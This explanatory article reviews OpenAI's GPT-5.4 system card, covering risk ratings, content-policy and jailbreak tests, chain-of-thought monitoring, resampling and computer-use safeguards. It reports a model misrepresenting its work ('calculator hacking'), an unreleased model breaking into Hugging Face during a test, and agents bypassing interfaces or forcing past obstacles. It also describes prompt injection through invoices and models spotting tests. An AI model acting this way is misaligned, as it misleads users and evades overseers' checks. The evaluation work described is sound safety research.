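# The GPT-5.4 system card and OpenAI's safety evaluations at launch

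## What did OpenAI publish with GPT-5.4?

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released the large language model GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. It published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) alongside the model. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests, risk classifications and safeguards. OpenAI collects its cards on its *Deployment safety* website, which it describes as a place to share how its released models perform in evaluations, which risks it measures and how it tries to improve.

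Most of the evidence in a system card comes from the company that sells the model. For GPT-5.4, the security lab Irregular tested the model's hacking skills, and Apollo Research tested its tendency to deceive and sabotage. OpenAI ran nearly all the other tests, some of them with questions that outside specialists had written.

### The model and its predecessors

GPT-5.4 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes reasoning text, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. OpenAI trains it to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different strategies and training strengthens the ones that succeed.

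OpenAI's launch post announced the model for ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex, and the API, which lets developers build the model into their own software. In ChatGPT it is called GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is also the name on the card. ChatGPT's Plus, Team and Pro subscribers received it first, in place of GPT-5.2 Thinking, while administrators of Enterprise and Edu accounts could switch it on early. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro the same day in ChatGPT and the API, for customers who want the best possible performance on hard tasks. It costs twelve times as much per token (a word or a piece of one), and OpenAI published no separate card for it.

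For safety purposes, GPT-5.4 differs from earlier general-purpose models mainly in how much it can do without a person at the keyboard. It is OpenAI's first general-purpose model with native computer use, which means it can read screenshots and issue mouse and keyboard commands. It can also keep up to a million tokens in context, enough for long jobs with many steps. A model that operates a computer can give bad advice, as a text-only model can, but it can also delete files, send messages or spend money.

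OpenAI never made a GPT-5.3 Thinking, so the system card mainly compares GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking. The 5.3 generation included GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised coding model, and GPT-5.3 Instant, a quick chat model that had appeared earlier in the same week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*. For coding agents and hacking, OpenAI compares the new model with GPT-5.3-Codex, whose coding abilities it incorporated and whose cyber safeguards it built on.

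How much GPT-5.4 appears to improve on earlier models can depend on which one it is compared with. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of navigating a desktop computer, OpenAI reported a success rate of 75.0% for GPT-5.4, 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 72.4% for people. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 74.0% when OpenAI let it see images at their original resolution, up from its earlier published score of 64.7%. The system card's scores for earlier models can also differ slightly from those published at their launch, because OpenAI tested the latest versions of those models.

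OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4 with stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the GPT-6 family, which includes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol as the predecessor for measuring progress.

### The launch documents

OpenAI's safety material for the launch consists of the system card, a short passage in the launch post and a research study on the chain of thought.

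The card is by far the longest of the documents, at more than thirty pages as a PDF. It has brief sections on the model and its training data, followed by a series of tests of everyday behaviour. The most common measure in these tests is not_unsafe, the share of outputs that do not break OpenAI's content policy, so a higher score is better. Some of the tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. Others use prompt injection, which places hostile instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a tool's output, to redirect it.

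The next part of the card covers the model's chain of thought (CoT). CoT monitorability is how well another AI model, acting as a monitor, can detect safety-relevant behaviour by reading the reasoning text. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of that text. OpenAI considers low controllability reassuring, on the view that a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it. The remaining sections apply OpenAI's policy on severe risks and describe its defences against cyber misuse. Several scores in those sections are given as pass@k, which is the probability of solving a task, or the share of tasks solved, at least once in k attempts.

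The launch post's safety passage is three paragraphs long and comes well below the benchmark scores and customer testimonials. OpenAI says it treats the model as highly capable in cybersecurity and therefore applies protections. These include monitoring and Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), a programme that checks the identity of security professionals before giving them wider use of the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI also blocks higher-risk requests from certain customers under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), whose prompts and outputs it does not keep. It acknowledges that its classifiers, the automated filters that sort requests, will block some legitimate work.

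The third item is *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (2026), by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, with an open-source test suite called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it only in lower-case letters. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored low. In the launch post, OpenAI took this to suggest that the model "lacks the ability to hide its reasoning", but in the card's web version it wrote that the result suggests models *might* lack that ability. The second wording fits the evidence better, because the suite tests whether a model can follow an instruction about style, not whether it hides anything.

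The card itself exists in two versions, because OpenAI has twice changed the web page since launch:

- 5 March 2026: OpenAI publishes the card.
- 17 March 2026: OpenAI adds an appendix on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that it launched that day.
- 24 April 2026: OpenAI updates the chain-of-thought section, where one group of tests goes from a reported improvement to a reported regression.

The PDF keeps the text of 5 March. The two versions agree on most subjects but differ on the chain of thought, so anyone citing the card on that subject needs to say which version they used. The PDF also has nothing on GPT-5.4 mini. The appendix is useful for the larger model as well, since its tables give exact scores for both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 mini in biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

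### The Preparedness Framework

The card's classifications come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second edition of a policy that OpenAI first published in December 2023. This edition, dated 15 April 2025, was in force at the launch. It covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Harassment, poor health advice and deleted files fall below that threshold, so OpenAI reports on them in a separate part of the card.

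OpenAI follows three "tracked categories" of capability under the framework. The first is biological and chemical capability, meaning assistance with laboratory work that could also be used to make weapons. The second is cybersecurity. The third is AI self-improvement, an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that would make the system more capable. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm and OpenAI can measure it. The harm must also be one that was not possible with the tools available around 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

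OpenAI has a second list, of "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track in the same way. One of these is sandbagging, when a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. The card has a section on sandbagging.

Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks that exploit them, all without human help.

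OpenAI may not deploy a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm, and it must protect the model with security controls during development. For a model rated Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be sufficient at that level, its rules require it to halt further development. The requirements also vary by category. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls, while a High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model causing harm of its own accord, when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale.

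This is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to the card's web version:

| Tracked category | What High means | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | High | Same as GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| Cybersecurity | Removal of existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | High | Same as GPT-5.3-Codex |
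| AI self-improvement | An effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Below High | Same as its predecessors |

The cybersecurity rating was the new one for a general-purpose model. OpenAI treats GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cybersecurity because the model scored above every canary threshold, the point at which OpenAI can no longer rule out High capability. "Treat" is OpenAI's usual verb for these ratings, and here it describes a precaution, which is weaker than a finding that the model can do what the definition of High describes.

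A rating starts with automated tests, whose results OpenAI staff compile in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company. SAG may conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. Test scores inform this judgement but do not determine it. If the model is over the threshold, SAG also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes the defences against each route to severe harm and gives evidence of how well they work. SAG can then recommend release, request more testing or find the defences inadequate.

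SAG only advises. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints SAG's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can act without SAG's participation. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. OpenAI can invite outside testers and expert opinions, but nobody outside the company has a vote. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, SAG found the cyber safeguards sufficient after reading an internal report. The card publishes a summary of that report, without details that might help attackers. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its testing, its results and its reasons for deploying, but allows redactions and summaries like this one.

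In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and Astra looked close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. By Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that it was the company's first Critical model. GPT-5.4 came earlier, when High was the top rating OpenAI had given.

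### How the press framed the release

The trade site Help Net Security titled its report *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*. The report opens with the controversy over an OpenAI contract with the US Department of Defense and says users were reportedly leaving ChatGPT for rivals, particularly Anthropic's Claude. The rest relays OpenAI's announcement and contains no independent test. The headline also fits poorly with the model's High cybersecurity rating, which is primarily a warning about what the model may be able to do. The Decoder came closer to reading it as a warning. It treated the rating as the main safety news and pointed out that a general reasoning model has a wider scope than a specialised coding model, and so a larger potential attack surface.

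Major outlets confirm the dispute over the contract. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It lost its Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, put the value at up to $200 million. According to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026), critics objected in particular that Altman had voiced support for Anthropic's position earlier that week. Altman replied that OpenAI's agreement contained the same core limits.

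The evidence that users were leaving is weaker. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude reached first place in US app downloads on 28 February, with ChatGPT second. Quiroz-Gutierrez added that Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60% and its daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year, so part of that growth came before the Pentagon deal. Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread widely on Reddit and X. Neither Axios nor Quiroz-Gutierrez said how many people had left, so Help Net Security was about right to use the word "reportedly".

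The safety material was probably not a response to any of this. OpenAI wrote that it had been improving the safeguards "over recent months", starting from those it introduced with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the contract dispute came to a head only six days before the launch. OpenAI could still choose how prominently to advertise that work, but its launch post presented spreadsheets first.

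## How often does the model produce content it should refuse?

The rate depends heavily on which conversations OpenAI tests. For harassment, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking broke its content policy in 21% of replies in conversations chosen for their difficulty, but in less than 0.05% of replies in a broad sample of ordinary ChatGPT use. In another OpenAI test, simulated users pressed the model over many turns, and about 2% of its replies broke the rules.

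All three tests use not_unsafe, which counts only unsafe responses as mistakes. They don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The March scores below come from the card's PDF, and the web version has the same text on these tests.

### Challenging prompts

OpenAI built this test, which it calls Production Benchmarks, around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. It already had an easier "standard" set, but models scored so close to the maximum that the results stopped being useful, a problem researchers call saturation. According to the GPT-5 system card, the harder conversations cover several languages and run over many turns, and an AI model grades the replies. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI described these conversations as close to a "worst case", typically very long and seeded with undesired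 replies from past models. To pass, the new model has to break the pattern set by those replies.

These are the March scores for three Thinking models, with a last column from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which came out seven weeks later:

| Kind of content | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | April score for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.959 | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
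| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.837 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.810 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hate | 0.841 | 0.979 | 0.943 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.928 | 0.953 | 0.987 | 0.961 |
| Violence | 0.855 | 0.909 | 0.831 | 0.877 |
| Sexual content | 0.934 | 0.961 | 0.933 | 0.940 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.913 | 0.991 | 0.966 | 0.948 |

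OpenAI described GPT-5.4 Thinking as generally "on par" with GPT-5.2 Thinking, with statistically significant gains in nonviolent illicit behaviour and self-harm. In the March figures, however, the new model scored higher than its predecessor in two categories, the same in one and lower in six. The failure rate fell from 7.7% to zero for nonviolent illicit behaviour, but rose from 9.1% to 16.9% for violence and from 0.9% to 3.4% for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI did not say whether any of the losses were significant, and it did not publish the number of conversations in each category, which a reader would need to check this.

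OpenAI's violence test very probably has 65 conversations, because every violence score in the April and July cards matches a whole number of sixty-fifths. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.831, or 54 out of 65, and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.877 on the April scoring, or 57 out of 65. On that estimate, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed 11 conversations and GPT-5.2 Thinking failed 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The March score of 0.909 for GPT-5.2 Thinking does not fit the pattern, which suggests that OpenAI had scored it on a different set of conversations.

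"On par" is therefore defensible for violence, but a test this small could detect only a large decline. A score of 0.877 would have to fall by roughly 14 percentage points for the drop to be statistically significant by the usual threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) renames the violence category "gore" and explains that it covers graphic or gratuitously gory content. Help with violent acts belongs under violent illicit behaviour, where GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.971. The lower violence score therefore suggests more gore but is little evidence of more help for attackers. Scores on gore have since fallen further, to 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 0.6 for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models.

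A bigger problem for any comparison is that the older models' scores keep changing. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, gave GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.953 on violence, but the same model scored 0.909 in March and 0.877 in April. Its score on nonviolent illicit behaviour rose from 0.923 to 0.993, while GPT-5.1 Thinking's rose from 0.837 to 0.990. The most impressive gain in the March table shrank from 7.7 percentage points to 0.7 by April, although GPT-5.4 Thinking's own score was the same in both cards.

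OpenAI's practice of testing the latest versions of older models could explain small shifts, but is unlikely to explain a move from 0.837 to 0.990. Changes to the test are a more likely cause. In July, OpenAI wrote that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, so readers should generally not compare scores across system cards. With the April baselines, GPT-5.4 Thinking scores higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking in four categories and lower in four, and the two averages are almost identical. The table with those baselines supports the phrase "on par" better than the table OpenAI was describing.

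The grader is sometimes wrong too. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.868 on hate, and OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. OpenAI's policy allows the model to translate such text.

### Simulated users

In a fixed test conversation, the model writes only the last reply, so the test can't show how the conversation would have continued. In OpenAI's newer tests, a simulated user responds to what the model writes and keeps pressing it about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI introduced these tests in the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), two days before GPT-5.4, because some problems may only appear over a long exchange.

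GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking on mental health (0.985, up from 0.975), emotional reliance (0.985, up from 0.953) and self-harm (0.977, up from 0.955). Most of the progress on mental health came with GPT-5.2 Thinking, when the score rose from 0.753 to 0.975.

These scores are shares of messages, so the chance of a bad reply somewhere in a conversation can be higher. If 1.5% of replies break policy, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one bad reply, assuming the failures are independent. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the true figure lower. OpenAI did not publish the length of the conversations or the share with at least one violation.

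It is also unclear how well the results carry over to real users. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's self-harm tests, both with simulated users and with fixed prompts. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses in live experiments, and it promised to investigate the disparity.

In *GPT 5.5*, his review of the next model's card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the tests establish only whether a reply broke the policy. He cares most about whether the reply helped or harmed the user. A curt, useless answer to someone in distress could pass the tests.

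OpenAI repeated GPT-5.4 Thinking's three scores in its April and July cards, unchanged to the third decimal. GPT-5.5's scores changed between those cards, with its mental health score falling from 0.981, slightly below GPT-5.4 Thinking's, to 0.820. OpenAI most likely reran GPT-5.5 on a revised test and copied the GPT-5.4 Thinking scores from March. If so, the July table does not show how far apart the two models are.

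### Representative prompts

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI piloted a method called resampling to estimate how often the model breaks the rules in ordinary use, which neither of these tests can show. OpenAI took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed details that could identify the users, and deleted the last reply in each. GPT-5.4 Thinking then wrote a new one, and an automated grader labelled the results. OpenAI also used this method to estimate rates of deceptive behaviour.

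OpenAI published the results as percentages with four decimals, which are hard to read. On harassment, the share of acceptable replies rose from 99.9441% to 99.9534%. Subtracting each from 100% leaves 0.0559% and 0.0466%, or 559 and 466 violations per million replies. The table converts all the categories in this way:

| Category | GPT-5.2 Thinking, violations per million | GPT-5.4 Thinking, violations per million |
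|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 595 | 471 |
| Harassment | 559 | 466 |
| Hate | 271 | 201 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 198 | 229 |
| Emotional reliance | 162 | 96 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 126 | 101 |
| Violence | 108 | 133 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 72 | 50 |
| Mental health | 54 | 27 |
| Self-harm | 36 | 27 |
| Extremism | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking did better in eight of the eleven categories. If no reply fell into two categories at once, its total would be about 1,800 violations per million replies, or one in 550. These figures are for the model alone, and OpenAI expects users to see a lower rate because it runs other safeguards around the model.

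Reporting the rates to four decimal places makes the differences between the two models look more certain than they are. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rates are all multiples of about nine per million, which would be the case if OpenAI had labelled about 111,000 replies. GPT-5.4 Thinking's rates fit a sample of about 219,000. If those sample sizes are right, the new model's extremism rate comes from two replies. The harassment rate fell, from 62 violations in the smaller sample to 102 in the larger one, but a drop of that size could be chance.

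GPT-5.4 Thinking failed far more often on the challenging prompts than in the resampling test, about 450 times as often on harassment, and the gap is too large to be chance. Most people never try to get ChatGPT to produce abuse, so most conversations give the model no occasion to fail, while nearly all the challenging prompts do. The challenging prompts are therefore better for showing how the model behaves when a conversation is already going wrong, and resampling better estimates how often conversations go wrong.

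The two tests can also show changes in opposite directions. In the March card, GPT-5.4 Thinking's results for hate, harassment and both kinds of sexual content got worse on the challenging prompts but improved on the representative ones. Its results for violence got worse on both.

### Checking the estimates against real use

In June 2026 OpenAI published a check on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used resampling to forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then measured the same behaviours in real conversations from one to three weeks after the launch. They also ran a similar test retrospectively for earlier models.

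The forecasts were roughly right. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were around ten times larger.

Resampling was most useful when the real rate of disallowed content had changed between models. Williams and colleagues found that resampling got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases where a category's rate had moved by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The challenging prompts got it right in 7 of 13, which is about chance level. That result is a good reason not to read the drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking's violence score as a forecast of what users would see.

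For GPT-5.4, resampling predicted rates about as well as assuming that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. Resampling came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, partly because the two models misbehave at similar rates. In the 11 categories where rates changed a lot, resampling came closer in 8.

The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Resampling predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product, mainly in the software that generated the replies, which they say they have since fixed.

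The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they describe as before the release, although OpenAI had announced the model on 5 March. They revised the forecasts on 20 April, after improving the method, and did not look at the real outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected errors in the figures for the rival methods, so they warn against treating their narrow win over the challenging prompts as confirmed.

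Some limits are harder to fix:

- The study left out business accounts, the API, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data. Its rates describe the remaining ChatGPT use.
- The new model writes only one reply, so the test cannot show how users would have responded to it.
- People may use a more capable model differently, and old conversations cannot reflect that.
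- According to OpenAI, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably never appear.

Models rarely recognise resampling as a test, an advantage that is hard to get with other methods. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were real or part of an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of resampled ones as evaluations, against at least 98.9% for a range of conventional tests. Resampling therefore makes it harder for a model to behave well only when it suspects a test.

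Outsiders can also try the method using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The researchers' estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

In April, OpenAI called its estimation method "still experimental", with "sometimes significant biases", and estimated about 560 harassment violations per million replies for GPT-5.5. In July, after major changes to the method, it estimated 86 per million for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the sixfold drop must come from changes in measurement. The estimate of 466 per million for GPT-5.4 Thinking may be off by a similar factor.

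### Jailbreaks

For the GPT-5.4 launch, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak test. The old test was adapted from the academic benchmark StrongReject. OpenAI inserted a known jailbreak into a request for disallowed content and graded the reply. It had already removed the examples that all its models handled safely, but scores were still high, at 0.959 for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.975 for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

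The new test runs over several turns and draws on red-teaming, in which people try to break a model's defences. The attacker can probe, adapt to the model's answers and escalate. OpenAI reports the results as a "worst-case defender success rate", where higher is better. The March card does not define the term, but OpenAI explained in July that the test gets harder as the attacker's budget grows, because the model has to withstand every jailbreak scenario and the grader has to judge every one correctly.

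This measure is much stricter than an average. A model that resists 95% of individual attempts would resist ten independent attempts in a row only about 60% of the time. The measure is also more realistic, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. But it is noisier, because a single grading error can turn a success into a failure.

OpenAI gave the scores in a chart and described only the ranking in words. GPT-5.2 Thinking did much better than GPT-5.1 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly better still. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had differed by only 1.6 percentage points on StrongReject, the older test, so the harder test separates them more clearly.

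Mowshowitz reported that GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking, and judged that a determined attacker would still get through. By July OpenAI was calling its jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive". It runs the test without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the real product, so the scores measure only the model's own resistance.

### Images, health, bias and factual errors

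GPT-5.4 Thinking scored at least 0.988 in all six categories of disallowed requests that combined text with an image. It had perfect scores on illicit behaviour and attack planning. Its score declined only on erotic content, from 0.995 to 0.990, and OpenAI described that decline as having low statistical significance.

The health results changed after the launch. HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own marking scheme. In March, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% on it, just behind GPT-5.2 at 63.3%. It also scored lower than GPT-5.2 on the Hard variant (40.1% against 42.0%) but higher on the Consensus variant (96.6% against 94.5%). OpenAI noted that GPT-5.4 asks for much less context than GPT-5.2. This makes its answers simpler and more precise when the user has already supplied the facts, but worse when something important may be missing.

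In April OpenAI recalculated the scores, which had been nearly tied, with an updated version of the test. GPT-5.4 scored 55.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.7%. OpenAI also began correcting for length, since longer answers have more chances to satisfy the marking scheme. After that correction GPT-5.4 was still 2.8 points behind, and 5.2 points behind on the Hard variant. It kept its lead on Consensus and was 2.2 points ahead on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models serve clinicians.

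On HealthBench, GPT-5.4's answers were longer than GPT-5.2's in March but shorter in April. GPT-5.4 averaged 3,311 characters in March and 2,275 in April, while GPT-5.2 averaged 2,676 and 2,645. OpenAI did not comment on the reversal.

OpenAI tests for bias with prompts in which a user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. An older model, GPT-4o, rates whether the replies differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. OpenAI chose the more than 600 prompts to be about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.0088 and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.00997, where lower is better. Mowshowitz wrote that he could not tell whether GPT-5.5's similar score was good or what it represented in practice. The test covers only bias based on the gender that a user's name suggests.

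The March card has no section on factual errors, but the launch post compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. Both figures are relative, so they do not show how often the model is wrong.

The choice of prompts also favours the new model. An older model has already failed on these prompts, but some of those failures were due to chance, so any model might do better on a second attempt. Mowshowitz made this point about the same kind of test for GPT-5.5, and expected the effect to give any new model a small advantage. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI had avoided this problem by measuring errors on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use.

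### Are the tests too easy?

When a test is saturated, models already score at or near the maximum, so it can show little about whether safety is improving. Mowshowitz considers the image tests saturated. The simulated-user tests and several rows of the challenging-prompt table are close to saturated. When GPT-5.4 came out, he judged its disallowed-content tests as a whole to be essentially saturated. Of the same tests in GPT-5.5's card, he accepted that some categories were not saturated and approved of OpenAI's choice to build the tests around the hardest cases. This later view fits the March scores better, because GPT-5.4 Thinking scored only 0.790 on harassment and 0.831 on violence on the challenging prompts, which left room for improvement.

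The 99.95% scores on representative prompts are high because violations are rare in ordinary use, and almost any modern model would also score high. The number of violations per million still varies a good deal between categories and models.

Jailbreak tests have a different weakness because they can include only attacks that somebody has already found. When OpenAI reported that it had fixed the jailbreaks testers found in GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, Mowshowitz presumed there were many more that had not been found. OpenAI had acknowledged the same problem with its prompt injection tests in December 2025, writing that they "overrepresent robustness" because it can test only against known attacks. The new jailbreak test reduces the problem by using an attacker that adapts during the conversation, but the attacker's strategies still come from past exercises.

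OpenAI says it uses the representative prompts "primarily as a check for potentially concerning regressions" rather than to measure progress, and that it would have investigated if the most safety-relevant categories had deteriorated more. A test on which models already score near the maximum can still reveal regressions, because the scores have plenty of room to fall. For example, GPT-5.5's drop to 0.925 on extremism was easy to see because three earlier models had scored 1.000.

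However, the check works only if the baseline stays constant, and OpenAI's does not. GPT-5.2 Thinking's violence score fell by 3.2 points between March and April with no new model involved, a drop about 40% as large as the one GPT-5.4 Thinking showed in March. In *GPT-5.6*, his review of the July card, Mowshowitz complained that changes of method had made many measurements incompatible with those in past cards. He would like OpenAI and its competitors to test one another's models, so that readers could at least tell whether a score is good.

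## Is it safe to let the model act on a computer?

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking almost always stopped for approval before making a payment, but it was much worse at undoing its own changes to files. OpenAI also tested whether hostile text could redirect the model, but only with attacks from the same data it had used in training. The March scores come from the card's PDF.

### How the model operates a computer

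In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, a research preview that used a separate model to work in a web browser. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), that model combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained the same kind of skill into its general-purpose model, which is why it calls the model's computer use "native".

The model never touches the mouse itself. A program written by the developer sits between the model and the computer, and OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, sets out how the two work together:

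1. The program sends the model a task, such as filling in a form.
2. The model replies with a list of actions, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type. Its first request is often just for a screenshot.
3. The program carries out the actions in order and sends back a new screenshot.
4. The model checks the result and requests more actions, until it has none left to request.

The model can also write short scripts that control the browser through a software library such as Playwright. Scripts suit jobs with many repetitions or conditions, and they can read a page's underlying structure as well as its image. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to switch between the two methods. With either method, the developer's program controls whether to run the model's requests.

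GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop use, and failed the other quarter. People completed 72.4%, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI took the human figure from the paper on the original OSWorld test. Success also depends on the job. On two tests of browser use, GPT-5.4 completed 67.3% of the tasks in WebArena-Verified and 92.8% in Online-Mind2Web.

A failed task can be hard to reverse if the agent has already emailed the wrong person or paid a stranger. Even a completed task can do damage. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) adapted 40 OSWorld tasks that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete into 45 tasks where the agent could damage something along the way. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history worth keeping. The agent finished all 45 tasks, but in 17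 of them (37.8%) it broke at least one safety condition. It did worst on tasks where it risked overwriting or deleting something. Having a second AI model check each action in advance reduced the number of tasks with violations only to 15.

Such runs count as successes in OSWorld-style scoring, so GPT-5.4's score of 75.0% is little evidence of whether it causes side effects. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's next model, had the same weakness. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder test with longer tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often forced their way past obstacles, and in about a third of tasks they bypassed the interface that a user would see.

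### When the model has to ask first

OpenAI's main protection against harmful mistakes is to have the model ask the user before a risky step. It trained earlier models to follow one fixed rule about when to ask, but it trained GPT-5.4 to follow written policies. OpenAI writes a platform policy for high-risk actions, and the developer can add a policy in the developer message, which contains an app's instructions to the model. OpenAI's instructions outrank the developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. Text that the model finds in a web page or an email should carry no authority.

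Suppose a company uses an accounting assistant built on GPT-5.4, and an employee asks it to pay an invoice that arrived by email. If the developer follows the recommendations in OpenAI's guide, the job would go like this:

- **Logging in:** The assistant can log in to the email account and the bank without asking again, provided the employee's request clearly covers both.
- **Reading the invoice:** The assistant treats the PDF as untrusted. If the invoice contains an urgent notice about new bank details, the assistant should stop and ask the employee what to do.
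- **Filling in the form:** Typing financial details into a form counts as sending them, so the assistant needs approval first, unless the employee has already approved that specific use.
- **Pressing "Pay":** The assistant asks again, although the employee requested the payment at the start. It should explain what it is about to do and what the risk is.
- **Meeting a security warning:** If the browser warns that the bank's site is unsafe, the employee has to take over.

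Each party can change a different part of this:

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The platform policy, which it can rewrite without retraining the model |
| Developer | Its own confirmation policy, and which sites and actions its program allows |
| Employee | What to approve in advance, and the answer to each question |
| Sender of the invoice | Nothing, if the model behaves as intended |

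Users could not set their own confirmation policy at launch. OpenAI wrote that the new design makes this possible, and that a user could, for example, make the policy stricter in some areas, but that it was not yet offering the option.

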